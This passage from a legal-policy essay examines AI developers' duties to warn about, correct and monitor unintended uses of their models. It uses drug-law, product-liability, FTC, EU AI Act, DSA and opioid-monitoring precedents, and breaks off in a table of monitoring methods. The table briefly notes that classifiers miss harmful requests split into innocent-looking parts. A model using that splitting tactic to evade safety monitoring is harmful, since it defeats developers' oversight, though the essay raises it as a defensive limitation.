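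Direct Sales never met Tate, but it knew what he was doing and encouraged him to do more. The Court thought the encouragement mattered, and suggested in a footnote that a supplier that kept selling to someone it knew was breaking the law might have fairly broad immunity if it did nothing to stimulate the purchases. The case therefore doesn't establish that selling to a known criminal is always a crime. The closest parallel is an AI developer that knows an account belongs to an extortionist and offers it a volume discount.

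The Court also distinguished morphine from ordinary goods such as sugar. A sudden increase in a customer's sugar orders might mean nothing, but the same increase in morphine orders can be very strong evidence that the customer is breaking the law. A general chatbot is much more like sugar. A model with its safeguards relaxed for approved security researchers would be closer to morphine, because the developer restricts access to keep it away from criminals. If one of those researchers begins sending far more traffic than the approved project needs, the developer has good reason to ask why.

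Trademark law is stricter. *Inwood Laboratories, Inc. v. Ives Laboratories, Inc.* (1982) concerned Cyclospasmol, a circulation drug made by Ives. After its patent expired, other companies sold cheaper generic versions in capsules of the same colours, and some pharmacists passed these off as the original. Ives sued the generic manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for trademark infringement if it intentionally induces it, or if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Under the second part, a manufacturer can be responsible without encouraging anyone to infringe.

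Even so, the generic manufacturers won in the Supreme Court, which reversed a ruling against them. The trial judge had found that they neither encouraged mislabelling nor kept supplying pharmacists they knew or should have known were doing it. In a footnote, the Court said it would be a "watered down" and incorrect test to ask only whether manufacturers could reasonably anticipate that some pharmacists would cheat. So even under this stricter rule, a manufacturer isn't liable for continuing to supply a pharmacist just because some misuse was foreseeable, and it must have some reason to suspect that particular pharmacist.

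*Cox* and *Inwood* are hard to reconcile as general principles. If Cox had supplied pills to 163,148 suspected trademark infringers, its legal position would have been much worse. *Cox* did not overrule *Inwood*, so for now a supplier's responsibility for a customer it knows is breaking the law depends partly on which law. An AI developer shouldn't assume that winning a copyright case would protect it if a customer used the model to run a shop selling counterfeit handbags.

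### What the FTC kept when it dropped the Rytr case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has applied similar ideas to AI. In 2024 it accused Rytr, whose review-writing template was mentioned earlier, of giving subscribers the means to deceive consumers and of acting unfairly. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service dedicated to generating reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman.

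In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC dropped the Rytr settlement in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, deciding that the facts it had originally alleged did not amount to a violation.

The FTC listed three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for giving others the means to deceive:

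- It supplies deceptive marketing material, which sellers then use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It "knows, or has reason to know" that the recipient will use the product to break the consumer protection law.

Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, and its tool could be used honestly, to give a genuine customer a first draft to edit. The FTC's best evidence of knowledge in 2024 was that some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. But it never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that these reviews were deceiving anyone. It didn't even allege that anyone had published them. Ferguson complained that the FTC's original theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and anything else that could help someone create a false advertisement.

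The FTC thus rejected liability based only on the possibility that customers will misuse a tool, but kept it for a supplier that has reason to know a particular customer will do so. This standard is stricter than *Cox* because a supplier can be liable without having encouraged the misuse. It also means a supplier can't escape liability by ignoring evidence that a reasonable company would have understood.

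The FTC was right that a large number of reviews doesn't prove fraud, but there are probably few honest reasons for one subscriber to need thousands of them. If a Rytr employee had noticed such an account, it would have been sensible to ask the subscriber what the reviews were for. If the subscriber had said they were for a hundred restaurants he had never visited, Rytr would have had all the knowledge the third situation requires.

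Developers shouldn't rely too heavily on this order. It is an agency's explanation of why it dropped a case, not a court judgment, and the agency had only two commissioners at the time. A later commission might well think that thousands of reviews from one account gave Rytr reason to know of the misuse.

The FTC's third situation could apply to the dosing case if the clinic-software firm misled its customers. Suppose the employee who opened the log found that the firm had instructed the model to tell nurses that its developer had approved it for dosing. The developer would know this was false, because its usage policy excludes dosing. From then on, the developer would be supplying the means for a deception it knew about.

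### Responsibility for the user and responsibility for the product

Without that kind of deception, the developer is probably not a party to any wrong in the dosing case. It didn't encourage the feature, and there may be no serious wrongdoing for it to assist. The clinic-software firm broke a contract and perhaps a rule about medical devices, but the nurses are using the software in good faith.

But these cases about aiding and contributing decide only whether a supplier shares responsibility for what someone else did. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court found that the platforms had no duty to cut off users they knew were misusing them, and added that even if they had, breaking it would not have made them accomplices to the attack. The Court therefore treated a supplier's own duties and its part in another person's wrong as separate questions. GlaxoSmithKline's failure to report safety data was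 likewise an offence in itself, whatever doctors did with its drugs.

A developer can be blameless for everything its customers do and still have duties concerning the model it supplies. For example, a developer may know that clinics are using its model to choose doses. If the model sometimes misplaces a decimal point, the developer has a duty concerning that error because the fault is in its own product.

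## When knowledge requires a warning or a correction

Drug law treats knowing that people use a product in an unplanned way very differently from knowing that the product is hurting them. The maker of gabapentin can know for decades that doctors prescribe it for hot flushes without having to mention that use on the label, especially since the FDA deleted its old knowledge provision in 2021. But if the company learned that gabapentin was causing strokes in women who took it for hot flushes, it would probably have to disclose this.

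### FDA warnings about off-label hazards

The Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 201.57*, 2017) requires a manufacturer to add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if nobody has proved the link. For a hazard that arises in an off-label use, the FDA may require a specific warning if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way and doing so carries a clinically significant risk. The FDA can also require the label to state that a common use lacks supporting evidence if most of the evidence shows that the drug doesn't work for that use or that its benefits don't generally outweigh its risks.

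The FDA approved terbutaline for asthma, for example, but obstetricians widely used it to delay premature labour. In 2011, after reports of serious heart problems and deaths among pregnant women, the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, against prolonged use for that purpose. The FDA also issued a warning about 19 deaths linked to excessive, off-label doses of Ocaliva, a liver drug, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA References Off-Label Use In Otherwise Bland Labeling Draft Guidance*.

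Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order changes to a drug's label, under section 355(o)(4) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guidance, explains that the agency can act on new information from a trial, a published study or reports of side effects, or on a new analysis of old data. The FDA generally intends to use this power only for serious risks. A company that no longer sells the drug must still make the change unless the FDA has formally withdrawn the drug's approval.

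The company has 30 days to propose new labelling or explain why it thinks none is needed. If the company and the FDA can't agree after a discussion period, the FDA can order the change. The FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists about 70 orders since 2008, but only six since the start of 2018, which suggests that companies usually agree to a change before the FDA orders it.

A general-purpose AI model has no approved label, so regulators won't normally send its developer such a letter. The developer also doesn't need permission to publish a warning. For most AI products in the US, the pressure to warn is therefore more likely to come from injured people or their lawyers.

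### The duty to warn after a sale

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is a 1998 summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts don't have to follow it but often do. Under section 10, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned them. A reasonable person would do so if:

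- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk that its product will injure people or damage property
- the seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk
- the seller can get an effective warning to those people, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these conditions to an unplanned use of a golf car. Roderick Jenks was riding on the back of one at a race weekend in 2006 when he fell off and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had put its only warning about riding there on the dashboard, where somebody on the back wouldn't see it.

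**Knowledge of the risk.** There was evidence that Textron executives knew of national figures on golf car accidents. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall wrote to Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the letter on. An AI developer could easily lose a complaint in its support queue in the same way, and the words "should know" mean that this may not excuse it. In the dosing case, though, the developer would have to know, or have reason to know, that the model gets doses dangerously wrong, not just that clinics use it for dosing.

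Textron knew which dealer owned the car because the dealer used to ask it for replacement stickers. Textron argued that Jenks and the speedway's staff already understood the danger. The judge replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume, not what the victim happened to know. A nurse has surely heard that chatbots make mistakes, but she may still not know that the one she uses sometimes misplaces the decimal point in a child's dose.

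A warning sticker on the back of the car would have reached the right person at the right moment. An AI developer can similarly show a warning in its own app. In the dosing case, it can email the clinic-software firm but has to rely on the firm to tell the nurses. If the firm ignores the email, the developer has warned someone, but not very effectively.

The Restatement describes warning people after a sale as typically a substantial undertaking. The maker of a million toasters may have no idea who owns them now. A developer with a list of API customers knows whom to contact, so its burden is usually much lighter. It could still send so many warnings that customers stop reading them, which is a good reason to save warnings for serious risks.

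The judge allowed the jury to hear evidence on this theory but did not decide whether Textron was liable. He also had to predict that New Hampshire's highest court, which had never ruled on the question, would accept section 10. Some states reject the duty. Illinois did so in a 2011 case against Ford, according to Bexis (2024), a writer on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers.

This disagreement may matter less when the developer runs the model itself. Textron sold the golf car once, but the developer supplies its model again every time the clinic-software firm sends a request. A court could reasonably treat a failure to warn a customer in December as a failure to warn at the time of supply, even if the contract dates from January.

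### The narrower duty to recall

Section 11 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the seller did not act reasonably in carrying out a recall that the government specifically ordered or that the seller chose to start. Bexis lists decisions from dozens of states that refuse to extend liability further, involving products such as forklifts and crossbows.

The courts give two main reasons. If manufacturers had to recall older products after every safety improvement, making improvements would become extremely expensive. And a regulator is better placed than a jury to judge whether the public should lose access to a product. In a California case about an over-the-counter medicine, the FDA had decided that a warning was enough while researchers finished their studies, and the court gave that decision serious weight.

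The cost argument is weak for a hosted model, since the developer can replace the model for everybody without collecting anything. The access argument is stronger, because withdrawing a general-purpose model over dosing errors would also take it away from people who use it to write emails. Section 11 therefore gives courts a good reason to hesitate before ordering a developer to withdraw a whole model, but it doesn't justify leaving a specific error in place. It also doesn't protect a seller whose product was defective when sold.

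### Upjohn and the eye injections

In November 1983, Dr Michael Davis tried to treat the inflamed left eye of Meyer Proctor, a retiree in Illinois, by injecting Depo-Medrol, a steroid made by Upjohn, into the tissue near it. He accidentally put the needle into the eye itself. The drug consists of crystals that dissolve over six to eight weeks, and it is very hard to remove from an eye. Proctor's retina detached, three operations failed to save it, and surgeons removed the eye in April 1984.

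The FDA had approved Depo-Medrol only for injection into muscles, joints and lesions. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Proctor v. Davis* (1997) describes how Upjohn helped to spread its use around the eye:

- Two eye doctors asked about this use shortly after the drug's approval in 1959. Upjohn sent them free vials and encouraged them to try it, although nobody had tested it on animals.
- It gave one doctor $3,000. He left his "very unsatisfactory" animal results out of his article, and Upjohn ordered 2,500 copies of the article for distribution.
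- It offered other doctors the help of its own writers, while one of its staff privately called some of the data it was receiving "lousy".
- It decided not to run animal studies unless its marketing department asked for an application to add the use to the label.

By 1983 Upjohn had received reports of patients losing their sight after accidental injections like Proctor's, but its label did not mention them. The jury cleared Davis but ordered Upjohn to pay about $3 million in compensation and $124.6 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $35 million.

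The appeals court upheld Upjohn's liability by two votes to one and reduced the punitive damages to about $6.1 million. It held that a drug manufacturer must keep up with the science on its product and tell doctors about newly discovered dangers, and cannot wait until it considers the link proved. This duty applies even when only a few patients are at risk. Upjohn already warned against injecting the drug into the spinal canal, so it could have added a line or two about eyes.

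Justice DiVito dissented. He pointed out that medical journals had reported cases of blindness since 1969, and that Davis himself knew an accidental injection could blind a patient. Davis had given more than 1,600 of these injections without such an accident, so DiVito doubted that another warning would have stopped him. Upjohn had proposed listing blindness on the label in 1980. Two months before Proctor's injury, the FDA told Upjohn to keep the existing label for the time being, but to revise it if important new information appeared. The trial judge did not let the jury hear this.

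DiVito makes a good point about causation, since a warning is only useful if it changes what someone does. But Davis testified that he would not have used the drug if he had known how hard it was to remove, and the jury was entitled to believe him. The majority also had good reason to distrust the argument that doctors could have read the literature, because Upjohn had paid for some of it.

The case applies less clearly to a company that merely tolerates a use. The majority said Upjohn's encouragement made its failure to warn "even more egregious", which implies that Upjohn would have had a duty to warn anyway. But in a later Illinois Appellate Court case about off-label use of Lupron, Abbott described the earlier decision as involving a manufacturer that had promoted the use. A developer that only tolerates a dosing feature could try the same argument.

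### Novartis and another company's terbutaline

*T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017) reached the Supreme Court of California before any trial, so the facts in the case are allegations. In September 2007 doctors prescribed terbutaline to a woman in danger of giving birth early. Her twins were born in October, and doctors later diagnosed both with autism. The family alleged that the drug had damaged the twins' brains in the womb and that the label should have warned of this risk.

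The twins' mother took generic terbutaline tablets made by two other companies, not by Novartis. Novartis had owned the brand-name version, Brethine, until December 2001, when it sold the rights to a subsidiary of aaiPharma. Generic manufacturers must copy the brand-name label exactly, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over its contents, so the family sued Novartis, which had been responsible for the label.

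According to the complaint, evidence against using terbutaline in pregnancy had been building for years. A small Swedish study supported this use in 1976, but American researchers could not reproduce its results in 1982. In 1985 a team at Duke University found that a single dose given to pregnant rats interfered with an enzyme needed for foetal brain development. A 1992 review concluded that long exposure might harm the foetus, and in 1997 an FDA official wrote to doctors endorsing a professional body's concerns about long-term use. By 2001 nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions were for premature labour. Novartis could have added a warning without the FDA's prior approval, but allegedly did not.

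The court allowed the family to pursue its claims. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”* reported that all seven judges agreed that a brand-name manufacturer owes a duty to patients who take the generic drug, but split four to three on whether Novartis could still be liable after selling its rights. The majority thought it foreseeable that the buyer would leave the label unchanged, since a warning would threaten about half the drug's sales. If selling the rights ended liability, a company that discovered a danger would also have an incentive to sell the rights rather than warn about the danger.

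Justice Corrigan replied that apparently no court anywhere had held a former manufacturer liable for failing to warn about its successor's product. The majority left Novartis several defences. The company could still argue that it had acted reasonably given what scientists knew by 2001, or that the six-year gap made the link to the injury too weak. About half of the complaint's studies linking the drug to brain damage came out after the sale, and the majority told trial courts to be careful about showing juries such later research.

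The case has a parallel in open-weight AI. Suppose a developer knows that its model makes dangerous dosing errors, omits them from its documentation, and releases the weights. Several companies then host the model and copy the documentation onto their websites. The developer can foresee the copying as easily as Novartis could foresee that aaiPharma would keep its label. But a hosting company can test the model and write its own warning, whereas a generic drug manufacturer has to copy the label. The Supreme Court of California relied heavily on that unusual feature of drug law and kept its general rule that a manufacturer need not warn about other companies' products, so a court might well apply the general rule to the AI developer.

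### Corrective action under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk AI system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

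In the dosing case, this duty would normally fall on the clinic-software firm because it is the provider of the finished system. The developer of the underlying model has no equivalent duty under Article 20. But the European Commission has a separate power to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to dosing tools that are medical devices, but the firm already has a very similar duty to take corrective action under the EU's medical device law.

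### Why the ability to update matters

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a person who suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet.

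Under the old 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first put the product on the market. This made sense for a product like a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls after selling it. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer generally can't use that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, so long as the matter was within its control, which includes being able to supply updates.

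Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and discovers in June that it makes a dangerous dosing error. The developer could fix the error in a week but doesn't, and the error injures a patient in September. Under the old rules, the developer could have argued that nobody could have discovered the defect in January. The new Directive keeps this defence only if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at any time while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The defence would fail here because the developer discovered the error in June, while it still controlled the model.

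The Directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, but it makes a developer that could have issued one but didn't more likely to be liable for the consequences. A warning may not be enough, since the Directive's recitals state that warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. The Directive also covers reasonably foreseeable uses, so a usage policy that excludes dosing would not by itself rule out liability.

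A developer would still have some defences. If its model is a component of someone else's product, it can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from that product's design. For example, the clinic-software firm might have cut off the model's answers after the first digit. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could cover a hobbyist's model but probably not every free download from a large company.

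Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company, so if a country is late, its older rules may still apply for a while. A developer needs to check the law in each country where it sells. It also needs to check whether an update is a substantial modification, because that can count as placing a new product on the market and could bring a model released in 2025 under the new rules.

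### Whether American courts treat chatbots as products

Sections 10 and 11 of the Restatement apply to products, and US courts have traditionally been reluctant to call information a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten what they picked, and needed liver transplants. The court said the ideas in a book were not a product. But it said aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and it suggested that faulty software might also qualify.

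The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as inadequate age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed, so developers whose models run inside other companies' products could face similar claims.

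Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury heard it and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. But other claimants are making similar arguments. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June. That month Florida became the first state to sue the company. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

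One of companies' three main defences to these claims is that a chatbot's answers are speech and that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive them. Conway declined to accept this at such an early stage but did not rule it out. The defence is weaker against a complaint that a company failed to check users' ages than against a complaint about what a character said. A claim that a company should have warned about dosing errors falls somewhere between the two, because the harm comes from the words in the answer, but the company is accused of knowing the tool was unreliable and not telling users.

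Another defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts bad medical advice. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it is hard to argue that somebody else provided them, although a company might point to the user's prompt. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. Character Technologies did not rely on it when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

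The defence most likely to succeed is causation. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He will probably have to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and that earlier treatment would have helped. If he claims that OpenAI should have warned him, he will face DiVito's question about whether a warning would have changed anything, since he might have clicked past it.

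If a court decides that a chatbot is a service and not a product, the developer may still owe its users reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. Product status makes a claim easier, especially in states that hold sellers of defective products liable without proof of carelessness, but a developer wouldn't be free to ignore a danger it has found just because its chatbot is a service.

### When the duty to correct begins

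These rules differ in many details, but together they support a single test. A developer that has credible evidence of serious harm should warn people or correct its model if the people at risk are unlikely to know about the danger and a remedy is feasible. No court or legislature has adopted exactly this test.

A developer should issue a warning or correction when it has credible evidence of a problem, even without proof. The FDA's rules require a warning on reasonable evidence, and Upjohn lost its case partly because it waited to warn. An error that the developer's engineers can reproduce is sufficient evidence, even if nobody has been hurt yet. A single angry email is not, if the developer runs the same prompt a thousand times and gets the right answer each time.

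Whether users already know about a problem matters more for warnings than for corrections. There is little point in warning nurses about an error they already know about. But if the developer can easily fix a dangerous error, it should do so even if every nurse has read about it, because a tired nurse may forget and the patient probably never knew.

A developer that hosts its model can nearly always do something to remedy the problem. One that has released the weights may only be able to publish a notice and hope people read it, but that is still better than saying nothing.

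A harmless unintended use does not require a warning or a correction. The developer of a coding tool may have excellent evidence that people use it to monitor tomato plants, and even know that it sometimes tells them to water too much. The worst likely result is that some plants die, and the gardener will notice. The developer might want to fix the error to keep its customers happy, but it has no duty to warn anyone.

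A rare but fatal error is a harder case. Patients prescribed low-dose methotrexate for arthritis take it once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. Suppose the clinic-software firm's dosing feature handles 200,000 requests a month. In one of every 40,000 requests, a nurse enters a methotrexate prescription in an unusual format, and the model changes "weekly" to "daily" in a fifth of those cases, giving about one dangerous answer a month. A nurse complains, and the developer's engineers reproduce the error in an afternoon.

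The evidence of this error is strong, and the error could kill a patient. Most nurses would probably catch it, but one who is new to the drug has no particular reason to suspect the answer. The developer should email the firm the same day and block the model from recommending daily methotrexate doses for arthritis while it works on a proper fix. It should do this even though the error would barely change its overall accuracy figures, its usage policy excludes dosing, and nobody has yet been hurt.

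## Whether a developer must look for unintended uses

A developer whose duties begin only when it knows about a problem has a reason not to look for one. In the methotrexate example, the developer had to act because a nurse complained and its engineers reproduced the error. If the nurse had kept quiet and nobody at the developer had checked how clinics were using the model, the error would have been just as dangerous, but the developer would have had a much better excuse for not acting.

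Some of the best evidence in the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, for example, comes from OpenAI's own moderation software, which flagged his messages. A company that had never built such software would have left them without that evidence, but it would also have done even less to notice that he was in trouble.

The law on wilful blindness covers only part of this problem, because a developer that decides, before it has any customers, to keep no logs doesn't suspect anybody.

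### The argument for a duty to look

The case for requiring developers to look has four premises:

1. Some unintended uses seriously harm people who can't protect themselves.
2. The developer can often see these uses when nobody else in a position to stop them can.
3. Looking would do more good than harm, even after counting the cost, the loss of privacy and the mistakes.
4. Developers won't look hard enough unless somebody requires it.

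Some unintended uses do serious harm. A patient can't check a clinic's dosing software, and a hospital can't stop a stranger from asking a model how to steal its files. This supports a duty to look for serious harm, but it gives a developer no reason to search for harmless uses, such as monitoring tomato plants. The developer will still come across many harmless unintended uses while looking for serious harm.

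How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on how it supplies the model, and with open weights it may see almost nothing. In the dosing case, only the developer has both the log and a reason to object. The clinic-software firm knows exactly what its feature does but doesn't want to draw attention to it, the nurse sees the doses but not the usage policy, and the patient sees neither.

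Most of the objections are about whether monitoring does more good than harm. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble partly because they assume nobody is reading. If they expect a reviewer, some will stop asking, including some who badly need an answer. Stored conversations can also end up where users never expected. In 2025 a US court hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. Monitoring also costs money, which matters more to a start-up with six employees than to Google. And it produces false accusations, and there can be many of them when misuse is rare.

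Opponents can also point out that the biggest developers already monitor their models, although no general law makes them. They have good reasons to, such as avoiding scandals and keeping spammers off their servers. But their interests only sometimes match the public's. A developer loses very little by banning an extortionist who pays $20 a month, but it could lose a lot by discovering that one of its largest customers has built a dosing feature. Voluntary monitoring will therefore probably be weakest where the unintended use is most lucrative. Outsiders have little data to test this, because developers hold most of it.

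Regulators have faced the same question with medicines, opioids and online platforms, and have given three quite different answers.

### Safety reports about medicines and devices

A US drug manufacturer must promptly review the reports of side effects it receives from any source, including doctors, patients and scientific journals. The FDA counts overdoses and drug abuse as adverse events, so the company can't discard a report just because the patient used the drug incorrectly.

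EU law goes further, since Article 23 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company that holds a marketing authorisation for a medicine to give regulators data on use outside its terms. A company with figures on how patients fared on an off-label dose couldn't withhold them on the ground that it never recommended the dose.

The EU's rules on medical devices come closest to what is needed for AI. They require a manufacturer to follow up its device after sale, partly to identify possible systematic misuse or off-label use and so check whether the device's stated purpose is correct. An AI developer could do the same. If a fifth of its business customers were using a model for something its usage policy excludes, the developer would need to change either the policy or the safeguards.

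These systems intrude little on patients' privacy, because the manufacturer receives reports about its product and doesn't read medical records. But they depend heavily on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, covering 37 studies, found that the typical reporting system missed about 94% of side effects. An AI developer that relied on complaints would probably do no better. Most nurses who spotted "daily" methotrexate would correct it without reporting it, and a nurse who didn't spot it wouldn't know there was anything to report.

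### Suspicious orders for opioids

US opioid distributors must actively look for suspicious orders. Section 1301.74(b) of the federal drug regulations requires them to "design and operate a system" that alerts them to such orders, and to report the orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

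The leading case is *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, in which Judge Pillard (2017) wrote the court's opinion. Masters sold medicines in bulk to pharmacies. In 2009 it paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders from internet pharmacies, and it promised to install a better system. Its new computer program held an order if it took the pharmacy's total over any 30 days above its highest monthly total in the previous six months. Masters' staff were then supposed to call the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it, and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the past month.

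Often they did none of this. Sometimes they deleted a held order, or cut it to a size the program would accept and shipped it. One pharmacy, City View, said it needed large amounts of oxycodone partly because it served two small nursing homes. Masters' file didn't contain the homes' names or the number of residents. Staff frequently noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but did not tell the DEA. The DEA revoked the registration Masters needed to sell controlled drugs, and the court upheld that decision.

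An administrative judge had earlier sided mostly with Masters, finding that the company had to report an order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was likely to be diverting drugs to illegal buyers. The head of the DEA replied that a suspicion requires far less evidence than a likelihood. The court agreed that an order was suspicious once the program held it, unless staff dispelled the suspicion. Under this rule, an automated flag was enough to create a duty even if nobody had read it, whereas in most areas of law an unread flag is weak evidence that the company knew anything. A distributor that doesn't want to investigate can report the order and refuse to ship it.

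This works reasonably well for opioids because the flags are informative. The customers are registered pharmacies, the products are few, and a sudden jump in oxycodone orders is hard to explain innocently. Pillard called attempts to obtain unusual amounts "powerful evidence" that a pharmacy is operating illegally. A classifier that reads conversations on every subject will rarely produce evidence that strong. If every flag created a duty to investigate or report, a developer would be tempted to make its classifier less sensitive, a more sophisticated version of what Masters' staff did when they edited the orders.

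The opioid rule also leaves a lot to the distributor's judgment. The DEA says the law sets no numerical limits on orders, though the monitoring system must comply with privacy laws. Hull's *DEA Administrative Decisions* (2018) reported that the industry was still complaining about the lack of clarity after the court's decision. Hull had worked on Masters' brief, so he was hardly neutral, but the complaint seems fair. The DEA proposed new rules in *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020), but the old wording was still in force in July 2026.

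### Why online platforms in the EU have no general duty

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes almost the opposite approach for online platforms. Article 8, in the text published by the Council of the EU, prohibits any general obligation on providers of intermediary services to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity.

SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties, asked a court to make the internet provider Scarlet filter all its customers' traffic for illegal copies of music. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow such an order. The filter would have been expensive for Scarlet, would have examined every customer's communications, and might have blocked lawful material. The same objections apply to monitoring chatbots.

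A hosting company still can't ignore illegal material it learns about. Article 6 protects it from liability for illegal material that users store only if it doesn't know about the material or acts quickly once it does. This protection creates a fairly strong incentive not to look for such material, and Article 8 leaves most of that incentive in place.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to a chatbot. The DSA covers intermediary services, including hosting, which it defines as storing information that a user provides. A ChatGPT user provides the prompt, but the model writes the answer. However, search engines are also intermediary services, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply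 with additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks related to illegal content, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that a conversation may not involve a search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has settled this yet.

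If they are right, OpenAI will have to look for unintended uses but will have no general duty to monitor. For example, it will have to find out whether ChatGPT tends to give teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, but it can do that with tests, surveys and samples, without reading every teenager's conversations. This distinction between studying a service and watching its users is probably the most useful part of the DSA for AI policy.

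### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system must run a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses relevant data, from deployers or other sources, throughout the AI system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, a company that already has a monitoring system under other EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, can add the required elements to it.

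Article 72 is mainly about how well a system performs, and it doesn't require the provider to look for customers who break the rules. But Article 9 requires the provider to use the monitoring data to evaluate new risks, so the provider can't ignore an unplanned use that shows up in the data.

The proposed delay to the high-risk rules has become law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The delay covers only Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Article 72 has little to apply to in practice until those dates, because Chapter III contains both the requirements that the provider is supposed to monitor and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The Commission doesn't have to publish its guidance on monitoring plans until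 2 September 2027.

In the dosing case, Article 72 would apply to the clinic-software firm, as the provider of the finished system. The developer of the underlying model has a monitoring duty only if its model is among the most capable, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how such developers can comply. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

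Companies that sign the code promise "appropriate" monitoring after release. The code's examples include:

- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous ways to report problems
- watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use
- logging inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy
- gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and about incidents that follow from them

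The last example comes close to a duty to look for forbidden uses. But the monitoring is meant to judge systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. One firm's dosing feature would probably be too small to count as one, even if it killed somebody.

### How developers look now

The large developers use several methods, and each has different blind spots.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
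|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | A conversation that resembles known misuse | New kinds of misuse, and harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts |
| Human review | Context, such as whether a threat belongs to a novel | Whatever nobody flagged |
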